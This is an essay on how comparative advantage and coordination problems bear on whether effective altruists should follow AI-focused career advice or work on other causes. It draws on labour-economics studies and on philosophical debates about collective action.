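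He is right about comparative advantage as he uses the term. In a large field, someone would make nearly the same choice whether they held everyone else fixed or counted how others would respond to their decision. But comparative advantage in Ricardo's sense still determines who should go where. Suppose there are plenty of posts, and one unit of research is worth p units of outreach. Carlie should do research if 2p is more than 7, which means p is above 3.5. Dave should do research only if p is above 4. So as research becomes more valuable, Carlie should switch first, and Dave should never do research while Carlie does outreach.

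Each of them can get this right by knowing their own abilities and p, which depends on how many people already do each kind of work, without knowing anything about the other person. This makes comparative advantage easier to apply in a big field than in a small team, provided somebody can estimate p.

### What this means for work on AI

Suppose that an average worker who joined pandemic prevention now would do 1 unit of good, and an average worker who joined AI safety would do 3. Someone who is average at AI work and twice as good as average at pandemic work would do 3 units of good in AI and 2 in pandemic prevention. Someone who is twice as good as average at AI work and eight times as good as average at pandemic work would do 6 units in AI and 8 in pandemic prevention. The first person should work on AI and the second on pandemic prevention, although the second is better at AI work.

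Comparative advantage can be a reason for someone good at AI work to choose another field, and for someone middling at it to choose AI. How often it keeps people out of AI depends on how much more good an additional person does there than in other fields. If AI's lead is threefold, many specialists in other fields will do more good by staying where they are. If it is a hundredfold, as Todd thinks plausible for AI risk compared with the best global health programmes, people would do more good in global health only if they were over a hundred times more productive there, relative to the average, than in AI. Hardly anyone with a reasonable chance of an AI job would be. The comparative-advantage reply therefore gives many more people a reason to stay in other fields when AI's lead at the margin is modest, or when AI has too few posts for the people who want them.

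*Comparative advantage in the talent market*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example in which people's skills don't match their priorities. Allison has a PhD in machine learning and a background in policy, but thinks animal suffering is the most important problem. Bettina is an economist who used to campaign for farm animals and now thinks AI is vastly more important. Each could find acceptable work on the problem she cares about most. The post argues that they would achieve more by swapping causes, whatever the true value of AI safety and of ending factory farming.

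Both fields gain if Allison and Bettina swap, because each woman has an absolute advantage in the other's preferred field. AI safety gets the better AI worker, and the animals get the better campaigner. If Allison were better than Bettina at both kinds of work, a swap could set back one field while helping the other. They would then have to agree on how much AI safety is worth compared with reducing animal suffering, which is what they disagree about.

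The post applies the same reasoning to biological risks, a field it describes as short of people. Somebody with the right skills might go into it even if they think AI safety matters more. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Greg Lewis, who did its research on how much good doctors do and decided that medicine wasn't his best way to help. Few other researchers in the community had qualified as doctors, and people working on pandemics need connections in public health. Lewis thought his medical background probably gave him a comparative advantage in biological risk, which was one of his reasons for choosing it.

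A shortage can also lead people to choose AI jobs other than research. Todd warns against the reasoning "I'm pretty analytical, so I should do research rather than operations", because the community already has many analytical people. He knew of several people who could have been researchers but went into operations, where he thinks they probably did more good.

The same argument applies to people with no particular talent for AI. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* (May 2026), Todd describes work on concentration of power as closer to social science, and says that AI risk also needs lawyers, historians and economists. An ordinary accountant, even one whose strongest skill is something else, might be the best available to a small AI safety charity, and might give up little by leaving a company that could easily replace her.

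The group people should compare themselves with depends on who would otherwise do the work. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* usually recommends the whole effective altruism community, but makes an exception where outsiders fill the important jobs anyway, as development economists do at the United Nations. A narrower group can mislead people. For example, someone whose friends are all starting charities may conclude that starting one is not their comparative advantage, even though almost nobody else in the community could do it. Comparisons with the general public can also mislead. Someone who could donate over $500,000 a year might still have a comparative advantage in direct work, because, according to Todd, some people already in direct work could have donated that much too.

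The relevant comparison group can also include people who haven't arrived yet. A commenter on the post imagined C, who is 50% better than D at operations and 75% better at research. Operations is the priority, so C takes an operations job and D does research. Later, someone better than C at operations, E, joins, but by then C finds it hard to switch. The commenter concluded that C should have chosen research from the start.

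The commenter says that C had a comparative advantage in operations until E arrived. By Ricardo's test, C's comparative advantage was always in research, where C's lead over D was proportionally larger. But C may still have been right to take the operations job at first, if there was one post of each kind and operations was valuable enough. Suppose D would do 10 units of good a year in operations and 4 in research, which makes C's figures 15 and 7. With C in operations and D in research, they do 19 units a year in total, compared with 17 if they swap. C's choice adds 2 units a year until E arrives, and C must weigh that against being stuck in the wrong job afterwards.

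## Whether people end up where their comparative advantage lies

The comparative-advantage reply predicts that people will sort themselves by relative suitability even while advisers keep recommending AI. For that to happen, four things have to be roughly true:

1. People can tell what they are relatively best at.
2. They act on it, even when it leads them away from the problem they think matters most.
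3. People who don't suit AI can find good openings elsewhere, and guidance on how to get them.
4. When one person takes or turns down a job, others adjust their plans.

None of these conditions has to hold perfectly, since other fields can cope with a few people in the wrong place. But if even one fails badly, that can be enough to send people into the wrong field. For example, an epidemiologist who knows where her talent lies may still end up in AI if she never hears that a pandemic team is hiring.

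### The missing price

In ordinary labour markets, wages largely steer people towards their comparative advantage. If a city has too few electricians, their pay rises and some plumbers retrain, starting with those who give up least by leaving plumbing. The plumbers don't need to know how many electricians the city lacks or who else is thinking of switching. Once enough people have switched, pay falls back and the rest stay where they are.

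Altruistic work lacks this signal because its beneficiaries don't pay for it, and some, such as chickens and people not yet born, can't. A charity's salaries depend on what its donors give and what it takes to hire someone, so a crowded field may pay as well as an empty one. In its article on comparative advantage, 80,000 Hours says that people could just take the best-paid job in an "efficient market for impact", where pay matched the social value of the work. It adds that no such market exists on a significant scale, and is unsure how well one would work.

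One substitute it proposes is to question hiring managers. An applicant can ask how large a yearly donation the organisation would accept instead of hiring them, and how large a donation it would accept instead of its next-best candidate. Here is an invented example:

| | Pandemic charity | AI charity |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the applicant | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| Value of the runner-up | $120,000 | $40,000 |
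| Good the runner-up would do elsewhere | $100,000 | $10,000 |

The applicant does more good by taking the job at the pandemic charity, even though they beat the runner-up by only $30,000 there, compared with $60,000 at the AI job. Taking the pandemic job also frees a strong runner-up to do $100,000 worth of good elsewhere, so the total gain is $130,000, compared with $70,000 for the AI job.

A manager can only give an answer for one organisation. To compare answers from two fields, the applicant also has to judge how much good each charity does with a dollar. 80,000 Hours tells people to adjust for this, but much of its critics' disagreement is about how much more good a dollar does in AI. Managers may also not know what their runners-up will do next, and having vacancies to fill may bias their answers.

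Surveys of employers come closer to a public measure of how much each skill is worth, but few people answer them. In 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, worked with 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism to ask leaders in the movement which skills it most needed. They surveyed 25 people at a coordination meeting, and a shorter version for other organisations received seven replies.

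Even a good survey of employers shows only which skills are in demand. People also need to know which skills others in the community already have, and 80,000 Hours had no survey of that when it wrote its article. It had the impression that the community had many software engineers, mathematicians and philosophers but few people with skills in the arts and humanities. A promising philosopher would therefore face strong competition, even though the community needed more philosophy research.

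Shortages can also pass before people finish training to fill them. In the comments on the 2018 forum post with the example of Allison and Bettina swapping causes, one person recalled that the movement had been short of web developers, then AI strategy researchers, then operations staff. Another concluded that whatever 80,000 Hours recommended would almost certainly not be the best option by the time they could do it. Someone from 80,000 Hours thought this went too far, because its staff already tried to allow for the problem.

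The remaining substitute is for people to compare themselves side by side, as Todd and Matt did. 80,000 Hours uses this method to divide its staff between research and coaching. It works there because there are few people and roles and everyone knows everyone else, but nobody knows the people and roles across the whole movement well enough to compare them this way.

For most decisions, 80,000 Hours therefore suggests starting with the job in which a person would do the most good if nobody else responded, and then adjusting for whatever they can learn about other people. This is sensible, because comparative advantage is harder to judge than personal fit. It requires knowing how well other people would do in every alternative, as well as how one compares with them in a single field. But the method relies mainly on people's own estimates of what they would achieve in each field. They will sort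 themselves well only if those estimates are accurate, and many readers start with a much higher estimate for AI than for other fields.

### How well students sort themselves

It is hard to measure whether people recognise their relative strengths, because nobody sees what they would have achieved on the path they didn't take. Kirkebøen, Leuven and Mogstad (2014), in *Field of Study, Earnings, and Self-Selection*, addressed this problem using Norway's university admissions system. Applicants rank up to 15 courses, and a central office offers places in order of a score based mostly on school grades. Someone just above the cutoff for science gets in, while someone just below it with the same preferences might be offered business. The two are otherwise almost alike, so comparing their later earnings shows how science affected the earnings of people who wanted it and had business as their next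 choice.

The researchers followed 50,083 people who first applied between 1998 and 2004 and looked at their earnings eight years later. Clearing the cutoff raised the share who completed their preferred field from about 46% to 62%. The estimates apply to people whose degree changed because they cleared the cutoff.

The study tested for comparative advantage by comparing people with opposite preferences. If students sort themselves by relative ability, the earnings gain from a science degree over a business degree should be larger for those who preferred science than for those who preferred business. Most comparisons between fields showed this pattern. In some pairs of fields, people earned less in their preferred field than they would have in their next choice, which suggests they cared about something other than pay.

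Heinesen, Hvid and colleagues (2022) also applied the same method to Denmark in *Instrumental variables with unordered treatments*. The payoffs to different fields were similar in the two countries, especially once the researchers removed fields that violated the method's assumptions. This makes the estimated payoffs more credible, but the comparison does not test whether students choose well.

Younger students are less likely to choose the field where their comparative advantage lies. *High School Majors, Comparative (Dis)Advantage, and Future Earnings* (Dahl, Rooth and Stenberg, 2020) used a similar design for Swedish pupils who chose a field at about 16, and measured their earnings more than two decades later. Pupils who preferred natural science to business earned 5.6% more if they got science, and those with the opposite preference earned 9.1% more if they got business. Had pupils sorted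 themselves at random, the second group would have lost about as much from getting business as the first gained from getting science. But only five of the ten pairs of fields showed sorting by comparative advantage. Three were consistent with random sorting, and in the other two, pupils tended to choose the field in which they were relatively worse. Dahl and colleagues suggest that those pupils either had poor information or wanted something other than money.

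Swedish pupils who only just got into a three-year academic programme earned no more than if they had taken a two-year vocational one, and in some fields they earned less. Dahl and colleagues think that these pupils, or the people encouraging them, may have been judging by the average earnings of academic graduates. A reader who hears how much good the average AI safety researcher does could make the same mistake by expecting to do as much.

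These studies give the first premise moderate support in favourable conditions. Students get years of grades in different subjects and can find out roughly what various occupations pay. A lawyer deciding whether to work on AI policy or biosecurity has less information. She may never have tried either, and even after a year in one of them, she will have no measure of how much good she did that is as simple as a salary.

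The Norwegian study also shows how much can depend on how other people adjust. Kirkebøen and colleagues simulated the effect of adding 100 places in science. The people who moved into science gained about $19,400 a year between them. They left places behind, including 27 in business and 19 in teaching, and the people who took all the vacated places gained more, about $46,100 in total. Those who moved into the vacated humanities places, however, lost about $88,700 between them. The researchers counted only the first round of moves, although each of those moves would have freed another place.

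In Norway, a central office fills each vacated place with the next applicant who wants it. Altruistic work has no such office. If an experienced biosecurity researcher leaves for AI, her employer has to find a replacement, and if it can't, her position stays empty.

### When people can't reach the right job

People who know their strengths can also be in the wrong job because someone has kept them out of the right one. In 1960, 94% of American doctors and lawyers were white men, compared with 62% in 2010. *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues, 2019) infers that many talented women and black men were in the wrong occupations in 1960. It gives the example of Sandra Day O'Connor, the future Supreme Court justice, who graduated third in her class at Stanford Law School in 1952 but could only get a job as a legal secretary.

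Hsieh and colleagues used census data on 66 paid occupations, plus work at home, to estimate how much this misallocation had held back the economy. In their model, employers may discriminate against some groups, those groups may find it harder to acquire skills, and social norms may put them off certain jobs. To separate the first two obstacles, they compared how pay changed over people's careers, because workers of every age benefit when employers discriminate less, while poor schooling affects a generation throughout its working life.

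The researchers estimate that better use of talent explains between 20% and 40% of the growth in market output per person between 1960 and 2010. In the main version of their model, lower barriers to acquiring skills account for 36% of growth and less discrimination by employers for 8%. The estimates depend on the assumption that the groups' relative talents did not change over the period. When the researchers assumed that people differed in their preferences but not their abilities, the fall in barriers still explained about a fifth of growth.

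AI safety has no barriers nearly as severe, and these percentages don't apply to it. But the study shows why people who choose sensibly among the options they have may still not end up where their comparative advantage lies. Access to training mattered more in the study than access to jobs, and some people in AI safety complain that the field's training is open mainly to one kind of person.

### Training that mostly produces researchers

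Clay (2025), in *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, counted more than 20 full-time fellowships that prepare people for AI safety work. As far as Clay knew, only three were for people who didn't want to do research, and none of those accepted more than 2% of applicants. Yet leadership, policy expertise and media engagement came top when 25 of the movement's leaders said which skills were most valuable to recruit. Most of the people Clay spoke to agreed that other roles needed recruits more than research did. Clay had spent about 30 hours on the question and reported low to medium confidence in the answers.

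Research fellowships also affect who does the field's other jobs. Fellows are more likely to stay in the field, so former researchers end up running organisations and doing policy work, even though their strongest skill is something else. Clay thinks someone who narrowly misses a research fellowship, at the 94th percentile for research, could easily be at the 99th percentile for advocacy.

A field that recruits only through tests of research ability could miss most of the best advocates. In a group of 10,000 people, 500 are in the top 5% for research and 500 are in the top 5% for advocacy. If the two talents are unrelated, about 25 people are in both groups, so a field that selects only the top researchers would miss about 475 of the top advocates. It would miss fewer if the two talents tend to go together.

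Some people who hire for such jobs disagreed with Clay. One said they would rather train a former researcher to manage than hire a manager with a business degree, because they could teach the researcher to manage adequately but could not give the manager enough technical understanding to set good priorities. A mathematician who had been a civil servant agreed, having once taught maths to non-technical people at an effective altruist organisation, all of whom dropped out.

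If these commenters are right, many research managers are in the right jobs, and research training is a reasonable way to produce them. The argument is weaker for campaigners or fundraisers, who may need much less technical knowledge. One of the critics also thought people were already putting a lot of effort into training for government and policy work.

Training in operations is scarce partly because employers are reluctant to take on inexperienced people, even when they are short of experienced ones. A beginner who handles payroll or visas badly can do an organisation real harm, whereas weak research usually wastes no more than a mentor's time.

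The commenter who defended hiring researchers also admitted that four colleagues they had hired had looked less committed to the movement's values than either applicant in Clay's example. The commenter thought the organisation might well have passed over two or three of them if the person reading their applications had not recognised what made them stand out. By contrast, the employer was familiar with MATS, a selective research programme, and knew what doing well at it looked like. Researchers can therefore show what they are good at more easily than other applicants can, much as Clay argued.

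Nobody knows how well the training sorts people overall. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that 80% of people who completed MATS before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10% founded organisations in the field. But MATS is unusually prestigious, and there is little information about what happens to people who complete most other training programmes. *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines (+ Interactive Visual!)* uses the term "employment marketplace failure" for skilled people who want to work on AI safety but can't find a role.

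Training programmes have begun to cover more kinds of work. ML4Good has added a training camp on governance, and a commenter writing nine months after Clay's post mentioned a new MATS track for people who want to build the field. Even so, the comparative-advantage reply requires people to be well matched to roles within AI, as well as well divided between AI and other fields. If a gifted campaigner joins the field and its programmes train her to be a mediocre researcher, she may do less good than if she had stayed where she was.

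### Working on a problem one ranks lower

The 2018 post about Allison and Bettina addressed the second premise. Its author had met little disagreement in theory with the idea of swapping causes, and the objections were usually practical.

One objection was that people would lack motivation. The author replied that many members of the movement had already switched causes at least once, so their motivation must be fairly flexible. For instance, the author didn't feel strongly about animal suffering but expected that watching videos of factory farms would change that. An 80,000 Hours podcast episode had already made the author more interested in the subject.

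The other objection was that people just don't do this, which the author took more seriously. Suppose that Allison can do 1 unit of good for animals or 3 for AI safety, while Bettina can do 3 for animals or 1 for AI safety. Allison cares only about animals and Bettina only about AI. The good that each cause receives then depends on both women:

| | Bettina stays in AI | Bettina switches to animals |
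|---|---|---|
| Allison stays in animals | Animals 1, AI 1 | Animals 4, AI 0 |
| Allison switches to AI | Animals 0, AI 4 | Animals 3, AI 3 |

Both causes do better if both women switch than if both stay. But whatever Bettina does, animals receive one unit more if Allison stays, and Bettina has the same incentive to stay. Neither has a reason to switch unless she can rely on the other to switch too.

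The author hoped that the movement could change this by admiring people who work on causes they rank lower and encouraging them to say so publicly. Two people could also agree to swap, though the author expected this to be usually impractical. A simpler version needs only one worker and a donor. If Allison moves to AI safety, the donor, who wants her there, gives money to the animal cause she left. The donation acts as a kind of price because it compensates her for going where her skills are more useful.

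The author conceded that such swaps would be limited because people's values, motivation and talents tend to go together. Somebody who cares about animals has often spent years learning how to help them. This supports the comparative-advantage reply, because such people will tend to stay in work that suits them without anyone organising a trade. But if 80,000 Hours persuades an experienced animal campaigner that AI matters far more, she is no longer motivated to do the work she is skilled at. The more convincing the case for AI is, the more the reply depends on people being willing to do work they now see as second best.

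Greg Lewis, the doctor who chose to work on biological risk, shows that people do sometimes choose problems based on their relative suitability. But his medical background made his advantage unusually easy to see, and he moved into a problem that 80,000 Hours already considered pressing. Someone like him would still get plenty of encouragement today, much more than a doctor whose advantage lay in treating tropical diseases.

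### Where people work, and where the money goes

The most direct test of the reply is whether people keep entering other fields while advisers recommend AI, but there is little recent data on this. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) estimated how the movement's people and money were divided in 2019, well before the organisation narrowed its focus. Todd warned readers to treat the figures as extremely rough. He used them to look for gaps and concluded that the most pressing one was broad longtermism, which means improving the long-run future in general rather than tackling one particular risk. Such a count can therefore lead an adviser to recommend something other than the most popular cause.

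Surveys of the movement also miss many of the people who work on its causes. One commenter on *How are resources in EA allocated across issues?* guessed that under 10% of the staff at several large animal welfare organisations read anything about effective altruism beyond animals, and that far fewer filled in the movement's survey. If that is right, these organisations already hire mostly from outside the movement, and AI-focused advice to its members would draw away fewer of their staff than the survey suggests. But the few staff who do come from the movement might be hard to replace.

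More recent surveys cover people's opinions. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* found that respondents gave AI risks and global health the highest priority, followed by biosecurity and animal welfare. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* adds that, for each cause on the list, at least half of respondents thought it deserved significant resources. So years of advice that put AI first have not persuaded members that only AI matters. But these answers don't show which causes people work on, because somebody can believe that global health deserves more money and still take a job in AI.

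Funding is indirect evidence about openings. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* estimates that Coefficient Giving and GiveWell account for about 80% of the money moved in effective giving. In 2025, GiveWell directed all of its money to global health. Coefficient Giving put roughly half of its money into reducing global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI, about 35% into global health and about 10% into animal welfare.

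There is still plenty of money outside AI, and some of it pays for jobs. But the amount of money isn't a reliable guide to the number of jobs, because a large grant for global health may go mostly on mosquito nets or medicine, while a small grant to an animal charity might pay for several campaigners.

### Whether advice centred on AI weakens the signal

An adviser who studies one field in depth and ignores the rest gives readers good information about only half of their choice. In the invented figures used earlier, an average worker does 3 units of good in AI and 1 in pandemic prevention. One reader has tried an AI course and found that she is twice as good as average, so she would do 6 units there. She has never tried pandemic work. She is probably average at it, but there is a one in ten chance that she is eight times as good as average and would do 8 units.

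If she has to choose now, she should go into AI, because she can expect only 1.7 units from pandemic work. If she could find out how good she is at both, she would choose pandemic work one time in ten and do 6.2 units on average. Finding out is therefore worth 0.2 units to her, minus the time and money it takes. Among 1,000 readers like her, 100 who should have gone into pandemic prevention would go into AI instead, for a net loss of 200 units. They would have reasoned correctly and would never discover the loss.

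The loss falls on people with an unusual talent for something else, the same people the comparative-advantage reply relies on. But it disappears if AI's lead is large enough. If an average worker did 100 units of good in AI, the same reader would do 200 there, and learning that she could do 8 in pandemic prevention would not change her choice. Anyone who accepts Todd's hundredfold estimate of AI's lead over global health can therefore treat the missing information as unimportant, at least for people choosing between those two fields. But with a lead that large, comparative advantage also does little to keep global health staffed.

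A further difficulty comes from the argument for narrowing the 80,000 Hours job board in 2026, which was that people mostly suit a type of role and not a cause. If this is true of accountants, then an accountant who is 50% better than average in AI safety is also 50% better than average in global health. Every accountant gives up the same proportion of their potential impact by staying out of AI, so none has a comparative advantage in any particular cause. No accountant then has a reason to stay in global health based on relative suitability, and other fields will keep their accountants only because AI organisations need a limited number. The comparative advantage defence works better for epidemiologists or vets, whose skills are worth much more in some fields than in others.

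Defenders can answer that 80,000 Hours doesn't have to advise everyone. Probably Good gives career advice across a range of causes, Animal Advocacy Careers advises people who want to help animals, and 80,000 Hours' own job board links to other boards that carry the roles it has dropped. If readers find these services, the movement as a whole could give better guidance than one organisation that tried to cover everything with too few staff.

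An older exchange shows why somebody needs to organise that division of labour. *Towards Better EA Career Advice* argued that the recommended careers were so competitive that most people who followed the advice would end up on their backup plan, and that the 80,000 Hours website had almost nothing concrete about backup plans. Staff replied that backup plans depended heavily on the person, and that ordinary careers advice already covered much of this. The author called most ordinary careers advice terrible because it was outdated and relied too much on people who had succeeded. A staff member agreed that it was usually bad, and said this was one of the reasons they had started 80,000 Hours.

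Specialist advisers can fill that gap only for people who reach them. An animal campaigner who already doubts that she suits AI will probably look for one, but someone who hasn't yet discovered her talent for biosecurity or animal work has no reason to look beyond the first website she reads. 80,000 Hours could reduce this problem without researching every field again. It could ask readers early on about any unusual skills or experience, and send some of them to an adviser who knows where those skills are scarce.

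## Whether the best choice for each person adds up to the best for the group

Defenders often give the two replies together, but each depends on a different assumption about other people. In its simple form, the marginal reply is that the next person should go into AI, assuming everyone else stays in their current job. The comparative-advantage reply depends on other people moving. Somebody has to fill the gaps that newcomers to AI leave, and somebody has to go elsewhere when a better-suited person takes an AI job.

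Mixing these assumptions within one decision can produce the wrong answer. Suppose a researcher does 5 units of good a year in pandemic prevention and would do 6 in AI safety. If nobody else changed jobs, her move would add 1 unit. But suppose her employer would replace her with someone who would do 4 units in her job and now does 2 elsewhere. Her departure then reduces the total by 5 − 4 + 2 = 3 units instead of 5. Suppose too that the AI charity has one opening, and the runner-up would do 5 units there or 1 elsewhere. By taking the job, she adds 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 units instead of 6.

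| What she assumes | Loss in pandemic prevention | Gain in AI | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else moves | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| Someone fills her old job, but she displaces nobody in the new one | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| Others respond in both fields | 3 | 2 | −1 |

If she counts on a colleague to take over her old work but forgets the runner-up for the AI job, she expects the group to gain 3 units when it will lose 1.

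### Choosing the right margin

80,000 Hours resolves the tension by keeping marginal reasoning and changing what it counts. Within a community that responds, the right margin includes what others will do differently as a result. If Amy takes a job that Bob might otherwise have taken, then:

Amy's impact = good done in the job − the part that would have happened anyway + good done by the person she frees

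People in the movement often remember to subtract what Bob would have done but forget the last term, so they conclude there is no point in taking a job that somebody else would fill. In his talk *How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?*, Todd (2017) apologised for his organisation's part in spreading this idea.

80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* (2016) describes how candidates' worries about being replaceable led to a worse result for the group. Several candidates for a research job at 80,000 Hours worried that they would be replaceable and didn't join. Robert Wiblin left his post as executive director of the Centre for Effective Altruism to take the job. A colleague at the Global Priorities Project moved half his time into Wiblin's old role, and the project then had to look for a new director. If one of the earlier candidates had accepted, the movement would have avoided two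 disruptive changes of leadership.

Todd describes this as a chain of replacements that ends when someone takes a job that would otherwise have stayed empty. That job may be in a different field from the first, so a person who joins an AI charity may in effect add a worker to global health. "Given where everyone works now" is therefore only a first approximation, because the person choosing needs to know roughly where everyone will work after these replacements.

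### One person's choice and everyone else's

Philosophers had already argued about whether effective altruists should take other people's behaviour as given. In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a 2015 review of a book by MacAskill, Amia Srinivasan calls the movement "profoundly individualistic". She says effective altruists each work out what to do by assuming that everyone else will carry on as usual.

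One of MacAskill's examples is an Oxford student who wondered whether to enter politics. He estimated from past cases that someone like her had a one in 30 chance of becoming a member of Parliament, and valued the attempt at £8 million. Srinivasan asks how anyone would make the same calculation for becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary. A completely different society is hard to value, and one revolutionary's chance of success depends mostly on how many other people join.

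The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2016), in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, accepts the description but denies that it is a criticism. "I am neither a community nor a state," he writes, and he can determine only what he himself will do. He can choose to work on changing institutions, but he must judge that option too by what other people will actually do. He also defends a division of labour between people who help the poor directly and people who campaign for reform. He says that condemning the first group is like condemning a doctor for treating the victims of a war rather than working to remove its causes.

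McMahan had earlier helped the philosopher Peter Unger write a reply to a version of this argument. Unger had urged affluent readers to give most of their wealth to groups such as Oxfam, and Martha Nussbaum objected by describing the world that would result if they all did so. Unger replied that he was addressing an individual reader in the world as it is. He assumed that most affluent people would still give little or nothing, even after his book had its full foreseeable effect.

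This is the marginal reply, with a condition that people giving it today tend to leave out. Unger could safely assume that his readers would not transform the finances of the rich world, but an adviser with millions of readers cannot safely assume that they will not transform a field as small as AI safety. McMahan is right that each reader controls only one career. But "what others will in fact do" includes what other readers will do after taking the same advice, and the adviser influences that.

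Todd quoted both philosophers in his talk. He agreed with McMahan that people control only their own actions, but saw some truth in Srinivasan's criticism. People who ask which individual action does the most good can overlook some of the best ones, because they don't consider how the community will adjust.

### Regan's game

In the 1960s and 1970s, philosophers discussed a deeper problem, which remains even when people predict each other's behaviour perfectly. The philosopher Donald Regan wrote a book about it in 1980. Broi presents his central example as a choice for Alice and Bob, who both want to do as much good as possible:

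| | Bob chooses A | Bob chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses A | 2 | 0 |
| Alice chooses B | 0 | 1 |

Suppose Alice and Bob both choose B and together do 1 unit of good. If Alice alone switched to A, they would do no good, so she is right to stay with B, given what Bob is doing. The same goes for Bob. Neither is mistaken about the other, yet they could have done twice as much good by both choosing A. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither person can improve the result by switching alone.

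Allison and Bettina could have helped both their causes by swapping jobs, but they didn't because they wanted different things. Alice and Bob can also fail to reach the best outcome for the group, even though they want exactly the same thing.

Two people with different talents can also both be in the wrong job even though neither should move alone. In Todd's example of Carlie and Dave, there is one useful post in research and one in outreach. Suppose Carlie already does research and Dave already does outreach, for a total of 6 units. They would produce 8 if they swapped. But if only Carlie moved, she would add nothing to outreach, because Dave would still hold the post there, and the pair would lose her 2 units of research. If only Dave moved, they would lose his 4 units of outreach.

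An employer could solve this by giving Carlie the outreach post, which would free Dave to move into research. So people may not reach the jobs that suit them unless someone arranges a swap or an employer is willing to replace a person who is doing good work.

### When individual choices do add up

In *"Doing Good Best" isn't the EA ideal*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, David Manheim argued that what is best for each individual is rarely best for a group. Manheim wanted people to spread across specialisms instead of crowding into the best one. A commenter posting as Ardenlk agreed that people should spread out, but saw no conflict between individual and group impact. Ardenlk wrote that different people do the most good in different places, and that if everyone maximised the impact of their own actions, the group's impact would be maximised too.

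In Regan's game, the best choice for each person does not add up to the best for the group. When Alice and Bob both choose B, each maximises their impact given the other's choice, but their total impact is half of what it could be.

Regan showed that when a group does the most good it can, every member must be doing the most good they can, given what the others do. Dietz (2019), in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*, explains that if one member could have improved the result by acting differently, the group could have done better too, since that member's action is part of what the group does. But a group can do less good than it could even when no member has a better option, given what the others do.

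The commenter's claim holds under the conditions advisers usually assume. If returns diminish smoothly and each person is a small part of a large field, there is only one split that nobody can improve by moving, and it is the best one for the group. In the example of 1,000 people, that split was 900 in AI and 100 elsewhere. The claim also holds when people differ in ability, as long as nobody keeps someone else out by taking one of a fixed number of posts. It fails where returns come in steps, because several people may have to move before anything improves.

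Even with smooth returns, people have to know what the others are doing. If all 500 people outside AI hear on the same day that the next person should join it, and each assumes the others will stay where they are, all 500 will move. The advice was good for one person, but every other field will now be empty. Unlike Alice and Bob, these people are wrong about what the others will do, and up-to-date information would prevent the mistake.

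Manheim replied that they didn't disagree, but had seen people tell others that everyone should do technical AI safety work regardless of fit. The error in that advice is simpler, because following it isn't even the best choice for each person.

### Dietz's argument against effective altruism

Dietz uses Regan's game to defend a version of Srinivasan's criticism. In the example, two donors can each give to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to very poor people, or to a group lobbying to remove immigration restrictions. Each gift to GiveDirectly lifts one person out of poverty. If both donors support the lobbyists, the campaign succeeds and lifts millions out of poverty, but a gift from only one achieves nothing. When both give to GiveDirectly, each does the most good possible given the other's choice, but together they miss the chance to help millions.

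Defenders of effective altruism had replied to critics that if one person's efforts would help bring about a reform, effective altruism already recommends them. If too few others will support the reform, they argued, it is unreasonable to ask anyone to waste effort on it. Dietz accepts both points and thinks effective altruism is right about what each person should do, but he considers it incomplete because it doesn't cover what people ought to do together.

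Dietz proposes team reasoning as a remedy. Each person works out which combination of actions would be best for the group and then does their part, instead of asking what they should do given what the others will do. They can still check whether the others are likely to do their parts, so Dietz isn't asking a lone donor to fund a hopeless campaign.

Dietz admits it is hard to say whether the movement has ever faced such a choice. Members of Giving What We Can, who pledge part of their income to charity, had given about $25 million when he wrote. Critics might say this money would have done more good if spent opposing Brexit or Donald Trump in 2016. But Hillary Clinton lost to Trump after outspending him by about $370 million, so another $25 million might not have changed the result.

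### Broi's replies

Broi doubts that team reasoning would help even in the game. If Alice misunderstands the choice, or believes that Bob does, she may have good reason to expect Bob to choose B, and telling her to do her part in the best plan won't change that. If they both understand the choice and each knows that the other does, Alice can expect Bob to choose A, and she can choose A herself just because it does the most good.

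The last step is less secure than it looks. Understanding the table doesn't by itself tell Alice what Bob will do, since B is also the best choice for anyone who expects the other person to choose B. Broi offers two ways to support the step. First, if Alice thinks that Bob reasons as she does, her own choice of A is evidence that he will choose it too. Second, team reasoning makes sense only for someone who expects the others to use it, and anyone who expects that already has an ordinary reason to choose A. Broi acknowledges that the question depends on unresolved issues in decision theory.

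His practical reply is more persuasive. Alice and Bob can't talk in the game, but real people can, and an individual might judge that getting in touch is the best action available. The movement's conferences and online forum exist partly for this purpose. Broi also thinks Dietz's political example doesn't fit, because one more donation to a large campaign slightly raises its chance of winning, whatever the other donors do. Finally, members of the movement would need to agree about what a joint effort could achieve, and they often don't agree when the goal is political change.

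In career choice, a lot therefore depends on advisers. Several hundred readers of a website can't agree to change jobs together as two friends could, and most of them don't know who the others are. They will probably learn about a joint opportunity only if someone looks for it and publicises it.

80,000 Hours said something similar in 2016 when answering Srinivasan. It compared her criticism to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only rabbits separately. It argued that such problems should be rare, because hunters who can communicate will agree to go after the stag unless they don't know there is one. It saw some danger of this in effective altruism and recommended more research into large-scale changes. Its 2025 decision to do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI makes it less likely to notice such opportunities in other fields.

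### Advice that makes itself true

A reasonable forecast that too few people will join a cause can also stop people from joining it. In *Doing Our “Best”?*, Hayward imagines Henry, a talented graduate who would like to work for political reform. An organisation called Doing the Best We Can tells him that reform would be extremely valuable but needs many supporters, who are unlikely to appear, so he should take a well-paid job and donate. Henry agrees, but then realises that many of his classmates have had the same advice, and that they are the supporters the campaign lacked.

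Henry can't solve this by assuming each classmate is equally likely to choose either path. Suppose there are 1,000 of them and reform needs at least 600. If they all chose by tossing a coin, the chance of 600 or more choosing reform would be less than one in a billion. On that assumption, Henry would do better to donate, and so would every classmate who reasoned the same way. In Regan's game, the same assumption leads Alice to the right answer, because A would be worth 1 unit to her on average and B only half a unit.

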